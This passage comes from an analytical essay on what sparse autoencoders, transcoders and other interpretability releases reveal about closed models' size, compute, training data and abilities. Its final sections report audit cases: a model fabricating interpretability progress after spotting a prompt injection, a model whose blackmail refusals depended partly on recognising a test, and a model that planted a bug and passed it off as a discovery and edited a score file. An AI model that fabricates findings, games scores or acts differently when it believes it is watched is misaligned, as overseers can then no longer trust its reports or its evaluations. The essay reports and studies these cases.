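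For the two mixture-of-experts models, the estimates are too low by factors of about 12 and 17. Such a model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller or equally large ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Every expert takes in a vector of length *d* and returns one of length *d*, so the residual stream looks the same however many experts there are. If each layer has *E* experts with *ad*² parameters each, and *k* of them run on each token, then

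$$N_{\text{total}} \approx L\,(4 + aE)\,d^2, \qquad N_{\text{active}} \approx L\,(4 + ak)\,d^2.$$

SAE files reveal *L* and *d*, but not *a*, *E* or *k*. If a developer gave each layer of the 6.4-billion-parameter model above 16 full-sized experts and ran one at a time, the total would rise to about 71 billion parameters, but the active count would stay at 6.4 billion and the SAEs would have the same shapes.

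In Qwen-Scope, the SAEs with 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have identical dimensions, although the second model is nominally about 18 times as large as the first. The Qwen Team also released wider SAEs for the mixture-of-experts models to capture finer detail. A rival might take unusual width as a hint of that architecture, but it would be weak evidence because researchers can make an SAE as wide as they like.

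The formula does come fairly close to the active parameter count for both mixture-of-experts models, and that count roughly determines the compute needed to generate a token. The match depends on how many experts the designers chose to run, so it may not hold for other models. Training compute can't be estimated for either model this way, because it depends on the number of training tokens as well as active parameters, and an SAE's shape contains no information about the training data.

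### What three studies of closed models printed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three papers are long and technical but contain very little about the closed models' architecture.

| | Gao and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Ameisen and colleagues |
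|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Layers | "5/6 of the way into the network" | "middle layer" | first, middle and final |
| Width | not given | the symbol *D* | not given |
| Parameters | not given | withheld ("medium-sized") | not given |
| Compute | fractions of GPT-4's pretraining | some plots without units | cost estimates for open-weight models |
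| Number of features | 16 million | about 1, 4 and 34 million | up to 30 million |
| Published alongside | code, SAEs for GPT-2 small, a feature viewer | feature pages | feature pages, code for the graph interface |

OpenAI's viewer shows features from both GPT-4 and GPT-2 small, but OpenAI released sparse autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, an old model whose weights were already public.

The fraction 5/6 might reveal a little about GPT-4's depth. If it is exact rather than rounded, which it could be, the number of layers is a multiple of six. That rules out most possibilities but leaves 48, 60, 96 and 120, among others. The researchers describe layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, as three-quarters of the way through, which is correct only if the numbering starts at zero.

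The researchers came close to revealing GPT-4's width through a training setting, which they set to a power of two near half the model's width. They give its value for GPT-2 small (512) but no separate value for GPT-4. If they had, readers could have estimated GPT-4's width to within a factor of about two.

The comparisons with pretraining compute are more interesting. To turn the 10% figure for GPT-4 with the SAE inserted into an absolute number, a reader would need OpenAI's private records of how performance grew with compute. A chart in the same paper may reveal more. It plots the error of GPT-4 autoencoders against the compute used to train them, and Gao and colleagues express that compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining. An outsider can estimate the cost of training an SAE from its dimensions. An SAE has about 2*nd* weights, and ordinary training takes about six operations per weight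 per token, so *T* tokens cost 12*ndT* operations. The researchers' code skips most of the work on inactive features, which could reduce this by up to a factor of six. If *f* is the fraction on the chart, then

$$C_{\text{GPT-4}} \approx \frac{c\,n\,d\,T}{f}, \qquad 2 \le c \le 12.$$

With invented numbers, training an SAE with 100,000 features and a width of 10,000 on 10 billion tokens would take between 2 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If the chart put that at one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, GPT-4 would have taken between 2 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This calculation assumes that the chart counts only the SAE's own training. It also requires a point on the chart whose feature count and token count the reader knows, as well as the width, which OpenAI kept private. A reader with this information who learned the width could estimate GPT-4's pretraining compute,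 so releasing the autoencoder's weights would have disclosed more than the width.

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic write that, for "safety and competitive reasons", they do not report the model's size, leave the units off certain plots and use a simplified tokenizer. They give exact feature counts, which is harmless because they chose those numbers themselves. Their scaling of the activations carries a less obvious risk, because it makes the average squared length equal *D*, the model's width. If they had printed the typical length of a scaled activation, a reader could have squared it to get the width.

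Ameisen and colleagues give more detail about the layers of their 18-layer research model than about Haiku's. They show sample features from layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 of the research model, but the same display for Haiku has only the headings "First layer", "Mid-layer" and "Final layer". Haiku's total of 30 million features does not give its depth either, because it is a round number. According to the paper's equations, every layer has the same number of features, so dividing an exact total by the number per layer would have given the depth. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion study by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), describes Haiku's size by calling it Anthropic's "lightweight production model".

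Ameisen and colleagues disclose one design detail of their research model. Its tokenizer has a special "Caps Lock" token, so it represents "DAG" as that token followed by "dag". They had to mention this because their main example is about acronyms. They do not state whether Haiku uses the same tokenizer. A competitor could copy the design, but doing so seems unlikely to be worth much.

### Whether redaction would work

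A developer that wanted to release an SAE for a closed model could try to disguise it first. One option is to rotate it, by choosing a secret *d* × *d* rotation matrix *R* and publishing

$$W'_{\mathrm{dec}} = R\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}, \qquad W'_{\mathrm{enc}} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}R^{\top}.$$

The decoder's bias needs the same rotation. The new SAE works on rotated activations exactly as the old one did on the originals, since *W*′<sub>enc</sub>*Rh* = *W*<sub>enc</sub>*h*. For an SAE with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a quarter turn gives (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The coordinates change, but the angles between the directions stay the same. Each direction also still has two numbers, so the rotation hides the basis but leaves the width visible. Rotation would also do little to disguise a transcoder, which would still perform the same approximate computation on rotated inputs.

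Adding false coordinates is not much better. A recipient would spot a block of zeros immediately. The developer could add the zeros and then rotate the longer vectors so that no entry is zero, but the rank of the decoder matrix would still equal the true width, just as the rank of a matrix of collected logits does. Filling the extra coordinates with random noise would raise the rank but would also distort the angles between features.

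Shortening the vectors should work better. The developer could multiply the directions by a random matrix that reduces each to, say, 1,000 numbers. The angles between them would stay roughly correct, so researchers could still see which features are similar, but the file would show only that the model's width is probably above 1,000. The shortened SAE could no longer reconstruct activations, a small loss for outsiders, who cannot record a closed model's activations anyway.

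The safest approach is to release no vectors. Feature labels reveal neither the model's width nor its depth. Each arrow in an attribution graph is a single number, so it doesn't reveal the width, and the graph also hides the depth if the developer removes the layer numbers, as Anthropic did when it displayed Haiku's features.

Very large tables of connections would be an exception. Ameisen and colleagues also compute "virtual weights", which measure how strongly one feature connects to another regardless of the prompt. Between features in two given layers, these form a matrix

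$$V = W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,W_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

with the encoder from the later layer and, for a cross-layer transcoder, the sum of the relevant decoders from the earlier one. The rank of *V* cannot exceed *d*. If a developer published the complete table for more than *d* features in each layer, an outsider could find the width by counting singular values, without seeing a single vector. Anthropic's published interface for the 18-layer model covers 2,931 features, or about 170 per transcoder layer on average, which is probably too few. The graphs for individual prompts are sparser still. After pruning, they often have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, out of the millions that a full graph can contain.

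## Whether training data can be inferred from features

An outsider might learn something about a model's training data from an SAE's features, but can learn nothing about it from the SAE's shape. A model trained on a lot of text about a subject learns to represent that subject, and an SAE trained on the model's activations may then have a feature for it. Someone who reads the list of features and their labels can then infer which subjects the training data covered, and perhaps how much text there was about each. For example, a list with thousands of features for programming errors and three for Swahili grammar would suggest that the training data contained a lot of code and very little Swahili.

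A rival would probably value knowing a model's data mixture (the share of each kind of text in its training data) more than knowing the model's width, because the rival could copy a good mixture directly. The first part of the argument that features reveal the mixture holds up fairly well, but working backwards from a list of features to the mixture is much harder than it looks.

### How common a concept must be to get a feature

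Templeton and colleagues tested on Claude 3 Sonnet whether how often a concept appears in text is linked to whether it has a feature. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), all of which a single unambiguous word can express. To look for a concept's feature, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, took the five features that responded most strongly at the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specific to that concept. The researchers also counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

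Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones seldom did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting one was slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n_{\text{alive}}},$$

where *n*<sub>alive</sub> is the number of features that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, but only about 12 million were alive, so its threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. The smallest had about a million live features and a threshold of roughly one in a million.

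An outsider with both SAEs could use the two thresholds to estimate how often a concept appears in the training data. Suppose the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure), with concepts appearing at the same rates as in the SAEs' text. A concept with a feature in only the large SAE would then appear between 800,000 and 10 million times. This estimate is loose because the upper figure is about twelve times the lower one and a concept at either threshold has only an even chance of getting a feature.

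Features cannot reveal rare subjects in the training data. To find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, Templeton and colleagues expect to need about a billion live features. For a model with a width of 4,096, an SAE of that size would have more than 8 trillion parameters. Membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular text was in the training set, looks harder still. A document that appears once in 10 trillion tokens is far too rare to get its own feature, so a feature list cannot show whether the developer used it. A researcher might find signs of memorisation in the model's activations on that document, but would need access to the model.

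A missing feature is also weak evidence that the data was missing from training. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. They point out that a model can refer to something specific by combining broader features, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. A rival would have learned more here by asking Sonnet about London.

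### Whose text the features reflect

The text researchers use to train an SAE can differ from the model's training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal amounts of English and French, then trains an SAE using only English text. The SAE's training does not penalize errors on French activations, so the SAE learns features for distinctions that matter in English. An outsider reading the list of features might conclude that the model was trained on almost no French.

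Templeton and colleagues write that it is unclear how far the link between how common a concept is and whether it has a feature depends on the model's training data rather than the SAE's. Anthropic trained the SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept that was common in one was common in the other.

Lists collected by Peng and colleagues show how strongly an SAE's features can depend on the text it was trained on. An SAE trained on news headlines had features for Hollywood, cats, and "how to" questions. One trained on speeches in the US Congress had features for postal reform, the national debt, and North Dakota. A third, trained on general text, had features for meningitis symptoms and two-digit numbers between 10 and 20. The third list comes from Anthropic's work on Claude, so both the model and the text differ, but the first two come from the same research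 project. Peng and colleagues treat the features as descriptions of the texts, which is also how social scientists use them. It would be a mistake to infer from the second list that the underlying model was trained mainly on congressional speeches.

How often a feature fires depends even more directly on the text. With the same model and SAE, a feature for legal citations might fire once in a hundred tokens of court opinions and once in a million tokens of recipes. An outsider who sees a table of firing rates, but not the text used to measure them, can't convert the rates into shares of the training data.

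A model with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. It still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE trained on it could find a feature for a common word. Such a feature would reflect only the tokenizer and the text the researchers ran through the model. Before treating a feature as evidence about training data, one would want to check that it disappears when the weights are random.

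Some features do reflect the model's own training. The SAEs for Sonnet were trained only on text, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, so Sonnet itself must have learned to connect the pictures with the words. The same feature was the most active one on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. A rival could learn from this that Sonnet can handle images and several languages, but anyone using Sonnet could already see that.

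Liu and Deng compare features with token matrices, which lets them read features without choosing any text to run. For one feature in Gemma-2-9B, the best-matching tokens included the English "your" and its Thai, Lithuanian and Korean equivalents. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models they studied matched a coherent group of tokens, although that share depends on their thresholds. The method removes the influence of the text chosen to display features, but not of the text used to train the SAE. It also requires the model's token matrices, which outsiders don't have for a closed model.

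### How much of a feature list is chance

Even if the developer trained the SAE on a perfect sample of the model's data, a second SAE trained on that sample would have a different list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights.

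The features have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them up. They scored every possible pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, score 0.96. An algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average score, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. The researchers counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both scores were at least 0.7, and only 42% of the features met this test.

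Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages. An outsider with the SAE containing the citation feature might infer that the model was trained on a lot of American case law, but someone with only the other SAE might miss this.

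In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text instead. They trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same strict test for a shared feature. The table combines their results for Gemma-2-2B with those of Paulo and Belrose. BatchTopK, a version of the top-*k* SAE, sets the number of active features for a whole batch of tokens.

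| Model and type of SAE | What differed | Features shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, top-*k* | seed | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, top-*k* | seed | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 28% |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 5 million tokens against 500 million | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 50 million tokens against 500 million | 29% |

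The smaller SAE runs often reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the largest, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a stable list of features. In one pair of matched features with moderate similarity, the feature from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens was for medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other SAE's feature was for mathematical expressions and code.

The Gemma figures may overstate the overlap between SAEs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries. That is very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, SAEs with different seeds would probably overlap less.

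Paulo and Belrose found that feature lists overlapped more when the SAEs used the older ReLU design, trained for longer or had smaller dictionaries. They also found that the features that fire most often tended to appear in all nine SAEs, and the rarest in only one, although there were many exceptions. Anthropic's SAEs for Sonnet used the ReLU design, which should increase overlap, but they were far larger than any that Paulo and Belrose compared, which should reduce it.

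Two SAEs might cover the same subject but divide it into different features. Ghosh and colleagues cite work from 2026 suggesting that unstable features lie together in regions of the activation space that recur from one seed to the next. If so, the claim that a subject is present could still hold, but counting features would not be a reliable way to measure the subject. In three SAEs for the same model, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the smallest, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

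### Traces of finetuning

Comparing two versions of a model works much better. Developers often finetune a finished model, which means training it a little further on a smaller dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to identify that dataset without seeing it. They ran the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text through the model before and after finetuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For the token at position *j*, the average difference is

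$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{\text{after}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{before}}_j(x_i)\bigr), \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

The comparison of the model before and after finetuning used only the first five tokens of each text and the model's middle layer. Even on unrelated text, the difference pointed clearly towards the subject of the finetuning. If finetuning on cake recipes had changed only how the model deals with cake, that difference should have been close to zero.

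To interpret the difference, the researchers inserted it into the model in place of a token's activation and looked at which words the model then favoured. They also used it as a steering vector while the model answered ordinary requests. One model finetuned on false facts about baking favoured words such as "culinary" after the insertion, and steering made it answer a request for a joke with a heading about baking cakes.

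They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 finetuned models had learned. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned a set of false facts from synthetic documents, while others learned to give bad medical advice or play a word-guessing game. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

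| What the agent had | Broad subject found (2 or more) | Specific details found (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences and 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The gap between the last two rows is a fairly clear case of leakage, because the agent learned more from the differences alone than from asking the models fifty questions. Language models did the grading, which adds some noise, but the researchers repeated the grading with other models and found little effect.

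The agent did not always recover the training text itself. One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from a dataset that contained only sequences of numbers. The agent identified the preference, but nothing in the differences pointed to the numbers, so a rival would have learned what the finetuning did but not how to repeat it.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every example in a dataset concerns cake, the model can reduce its error by favouring cake in every context. To test this, they took the part of the finetuned model's activation that lay along the difference between the two models' activations, and replaced it with the original model's value. The finetuned model then predicted its finetuning data less well. Two of the three models they tested also predicted ordinary text better, as expected if a constant bias towards the finetuning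 topic had been hurting those predictions. The third, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on ordinary text, but it did about as badly when they replaced other directions.

Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removes most of the trace. The researchers tested this on three small models, adding ordinary text to 40,000 finetuning documents. Even one ordinary document for every ten finetuning documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well too. Broad finetuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace, and training on a moderately specialised field left a trace of intermediate strength.

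The method requires activations from both versions of the model, and normally the model itself to interpret the result. Anyone can get these if both sets of weights are public. For a closed model, the developer would have to release the difference vectors and a readable description of them, such as the words they make more likely. A developer might do this without much thought in a paper about a specialised model for a hospital or an intelligence agency.

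### Shared dictionaries for two models

Researchers can also compare two versions of a model with a crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one shared dictionary of features for both, and look for features that only one version uses. Minder and colleagues mention earlier work that applied crosscoders to chat tuning and found several interesting signals after correcting problems with the method. In a related technique, researchers take an SAE trained on the original model, continue training it on the finetuned one, and track which features change.

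In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) built a shared dictionary for two models without using either model's activations. They described each of about 80 million words of public text with 770 numbers. Of these, 768 came from a separate language model and represented the word's meaning in context, and the other two were the probabilities that the models being compared gave the word. An SAE with 3,000 features then sorted the words into groups. Tjuatja and Neubig kept groups where one model did clearly better, for example where the median difference in probability was above 0.1.

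Chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predicted the text as a whole less well than the originals, but the dictionary picked out features of dialogue and conversation where they did better. One could guess from this that they had been trained on conversations. Such a guess can be wrong, however. Within each family, the 13-billion-parameter model was better than the 7-billion-parameter one at archaic spelling and dialect. The two sizes presumably learned from much the same data, so the larger model's advantage probably comes from its size rather than from a larger share of old books.

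### Excerpts shown beside features

A feature page that shows excerpts from the private training set leaks that data directly, without any need for inference. For 12 million live features, with 20 excerpts of 50 tokens per feature, a full set of pages would contain 12 billion tokens, though with many repeats. The strongest excerpts also tend to be the clearest examples of each subject, so the page for a feature on an unusual subject might show text that a rival lacks.

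Templeton and colleagues took the examples they display for each feature from the 20 passages in their SAE dataset that activated it most strongly. The passages include what look like film subtitles, a chat log, and posts from a link-sharing site with usernames. They may well be public text and might not be samples of what Sonnet read, although the SAE data resembled Sonnet's pretraining data. The researchers cite two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and thank a colleague for helping to curate datasets for visualising features.

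Text that a model generates may also reveal training data. When the researchers amplified a feature for errors in code, Sonnet produced a made-up error message containing a real person's name. The name, which the researchers removed before publication, may have come from the training data.

A developer can avoid most of this by running public text through the model and showing examples only from that text. Some features might then have no good examples, especially those for subjects found only in private data, but most labels should remain usable. Releasing only the SAE's weights is safer in this respect because they contain no readable passages, even if the SAE was trained on proprietary text, as with Qwen-Scope.

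### Estimating the whole mixture

Data proportions can be inferred more directly from a tokenizer than from any of these artefacts, and doing so requires no interpretability research. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokenizer stores these merges in order, and the order shows which pairs were most common in the text used to build it. Hayase and colleagues (2024) infer data proportions from these merge rules.

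An example with invented numbers shows the principle. Suppose one pair of letters appears 30 times per thousand characters in English and 5 times in code, while another appears 10 times in English and 25 times in code. If English makes up a share *p* of the text and code the rest, the pairs appear 5 + 25*p* and 25 − 15*p* times per thousand characters. If the tokenizer merged the first pair before the second, then

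$$5 + 25p \ge 25 - 15p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \ge 0.5.$$

A single merge shows only that at least half of the text was English, but a tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges. Each adds a similar constraint, so together they can narrow the range considerably. The estimate applies to the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Interpretability papers could also expose parts of a private tokenizer by colouring text token by token. Anthropic used a simplified tokenizer in its Sonnet paper, which would have reduced that risk.

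The order of a tokenizer's merges follows from counts in its training text, but no similar rule connects a feature list with the model's training data mixture. A feature list also depends on the SAE's training text, size and random seed. Comparing activations from before and after pretraining does not help much either, because the model's weights are random before pretraining and provide no useful baseline to subtract.

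Training data is harder to infer when it is varied. Suppose that training on a single subject shifts the average activation by 1 unit in that subject's direction. If the developer mixes 100 subjects equally, and their directions are at right angles, each contributes only 0.01 units and the total shift is 0.1. A rival would have to pick out a hundred faint signals and measure each accurately enough to recover the shares. With a narrow dataset, the rival has to identify only one strong signal, and a rough answer such as "medical advice" may be enough. A developer therefore has more reason to check an artefact from a model finetuned for one sensitive purpose than an SAE from a general-purpose model.

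## What studies of closed frontier models show about their abilities

A rival can learn little about a broad training mixture from a list of features, but some studies also describe how a closed model carries out particular tasks. A rival might learn something about the model's abilities from these studies that it couldn't learn by using the model or reading its benchmark scores.

A study might explain how a familiar ability works, reveal an ability that nobody suspected, or show that the developer can inspect models of a certain size. Revealing an unsuspected ability would probably help a rival most, because the rival would learn that the ability is possible and worth trying to reproduce. An explanation helps only if the rival can use it to build a better model. Findings about the developer's inspection tools mostly concern its safety work.

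The studies below all come from Anthropic and describe its own Claude models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the same models.

### Two-step facts, rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because these graphs only approximate the model, the researchers tested them by changing the strength of groups of features in the real model and checking whether the output changed as the graphs predicted. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

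The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found using a prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

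Some agreement between the graph and the experiment is automatic. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

In the second example, Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The text alone doesn't show when Haiku chose "rabbit", but the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. They also tried to steer the ending towards "green" at each token in turn, and only steering at the line break had any effect. In a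 random sample of 25 poems, they planted "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the planted word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder missed some of the features.

Haiku adds two-digit numbers in an unusual way. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another computes that the sum ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it gave the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A rival that relied on this explanation would have got the method wrong.

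The last-digit feature also fires in text that isn't obviously about addition. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because the year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

All three mechanisms explain abilities that any customer could already see. A rival could ask Haiku for thousands of capitals, couplets and sums and score the answers. It could also test for memorisation by asking questions that are unlikely to appear in print with their answers. The explanations might still help a rival if they suggested a better way to build a model. But Haiku acquired these mechanisms in training, without anyone at Anthropic designing them, and a rival's models may well have acquired similar ones.

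The study comes closest to measuring capability in a comparison across languages. The researchers ran paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations through Haiku and a smaller model, and counted how many features were active on both versions of a text. Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems. A rival might take the overlap as a rough sign of general ability, but a benchmark would be more informative because the study compared only two models.

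Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The examples therefore show that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how often it uses them.

### Noticing a planted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. He told a model that researchers might plant a thought in it and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, he added a concept's steering vector to the model's activations. When he added a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported a thought related to loudness or shouting, before its own words could have revealed the concept to it.

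When a concept was planted at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 noticed and named it about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, none of the released models claimed to notice anything. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the models may have invented the other details in their answers.

This ability is more likely to have been unsuspected than adding or rhyming. Customers can't change a closed model's activations, and asking a model about its inner states is a poor substitute because it may make up an answer. But the ability isn't unique to Claude. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reproduced the detection result in large open-source models. Those models could tell that something was odd but couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete concepts.

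Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found the ability in open-weight models, which anyone can download, again with no false alarms. Base models, which have had only their initial training on text, lacked it. It appeared when developers trained the models to prefer some answers over others. Lindsey noticed that later training affected Claude's results, but the open-weight research is more specific about which kind of training matters. A rival that wanted to strengthen or remove the ability would therefore learn more from open-weight models than from the results on Claude.

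### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. It translates an activation into the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute a *d* × *d* matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

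The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token *t* would alter the model's final vector at the same token or a later one, *t*′. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects specific to one text. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, normalise the result and multiply that by the unembedding matrix to get logits.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These percentages partly depend on how well the lens captures the hidden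 step, so a rival couldn't use them to rank the models' reasoning.

The lens also supports the earlier finding about rhymes, using a different method on a newer model. Sonnet 4.5 had planned to end a line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Some of the results would be hard to obtain from outputs alone. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", while the model wrote only the sentence. A customer would see the same text whether or not the model had done the calculation. Across many trials of this kind, larger models tended to succeed more often, but the models had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while also holding an unrelated concept in mind.

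To test which abilities depend on these silent words, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a range of layers. Sonnet 4.5 still answered multiple-choice questions and judged sentiment about as well as before. But in the heaviest version of the test, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did much worse on translation and summarisation than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems fell far less when it could write out its steps.

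A rival could learn from this that silent reasoning depends on a small part of the activation that accounts for at most a tenth of its variance. This finding is about language models in general, and others can check it on other models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

The same paper describes a training technique that a rival could copy more directly. Gurnee and colleagues stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on Anthropic's written principles. The model then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, although the researchers hadn't trained it on that behaviour. They used the technique to improve conduct rather than skill, but they describe it as a general way to shape a model's internal thoughts. A rival might try to improve skill by training a model on reflections about how to solve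 problems.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A system card is the report a developer publishes on its tests of a new model. Gurnee and colleagues return to a case from the card for Claude Opus 4.5. An automated tester invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, then supplied fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results. This suggests that it had recognised a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text it retrieves, and had not overlooked the results, as one might think from its answer alone.

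In this case the output made the model look less perceptive than it was. A rival could still test how well Opus 4.5 spots such attacks by trying many of them on the public model and asking it what it noticed.

A second case concerns Sonnet 4.5's score on a blackmail safety test. In the test scenario, the model has access to a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

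The original score of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, which someone who saw only the score would not know. Someone who read the model's reasoning might have suspected this but couldn't have shown it. Removing so many directions may also have disturbed the model in other ways, so the lost awareness may not explain all 13 attempts. Even with the directions removed, the model refused in 93% of runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The result concerns how the model tends to behave, not how capable it is. A rival could use it to question Anthropic's safety claims, but probably not to build a better model.

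Other cases come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. After failing to find a bug in a codebase, the model decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it began to describe the change. In another case, the model edited the file of scores instead of improving a system's performance as it was supposed to. These cases reveal weaknesses that a competitor might like to know about, but the transcripts alone show the behaviour.

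### The age of the models and what Anthropic can inspect

Anthropic dates its summaries of the two later studies to 29 October 2025 (*Signs of introspection in large language models*) and 6 July 2026 (*A global workspace in language models*). When each study came out, customers had already been able to use all the main models for months.

| Study | Published | Newest public model studied | Model released | Gap |
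|---|---|---|---|---|
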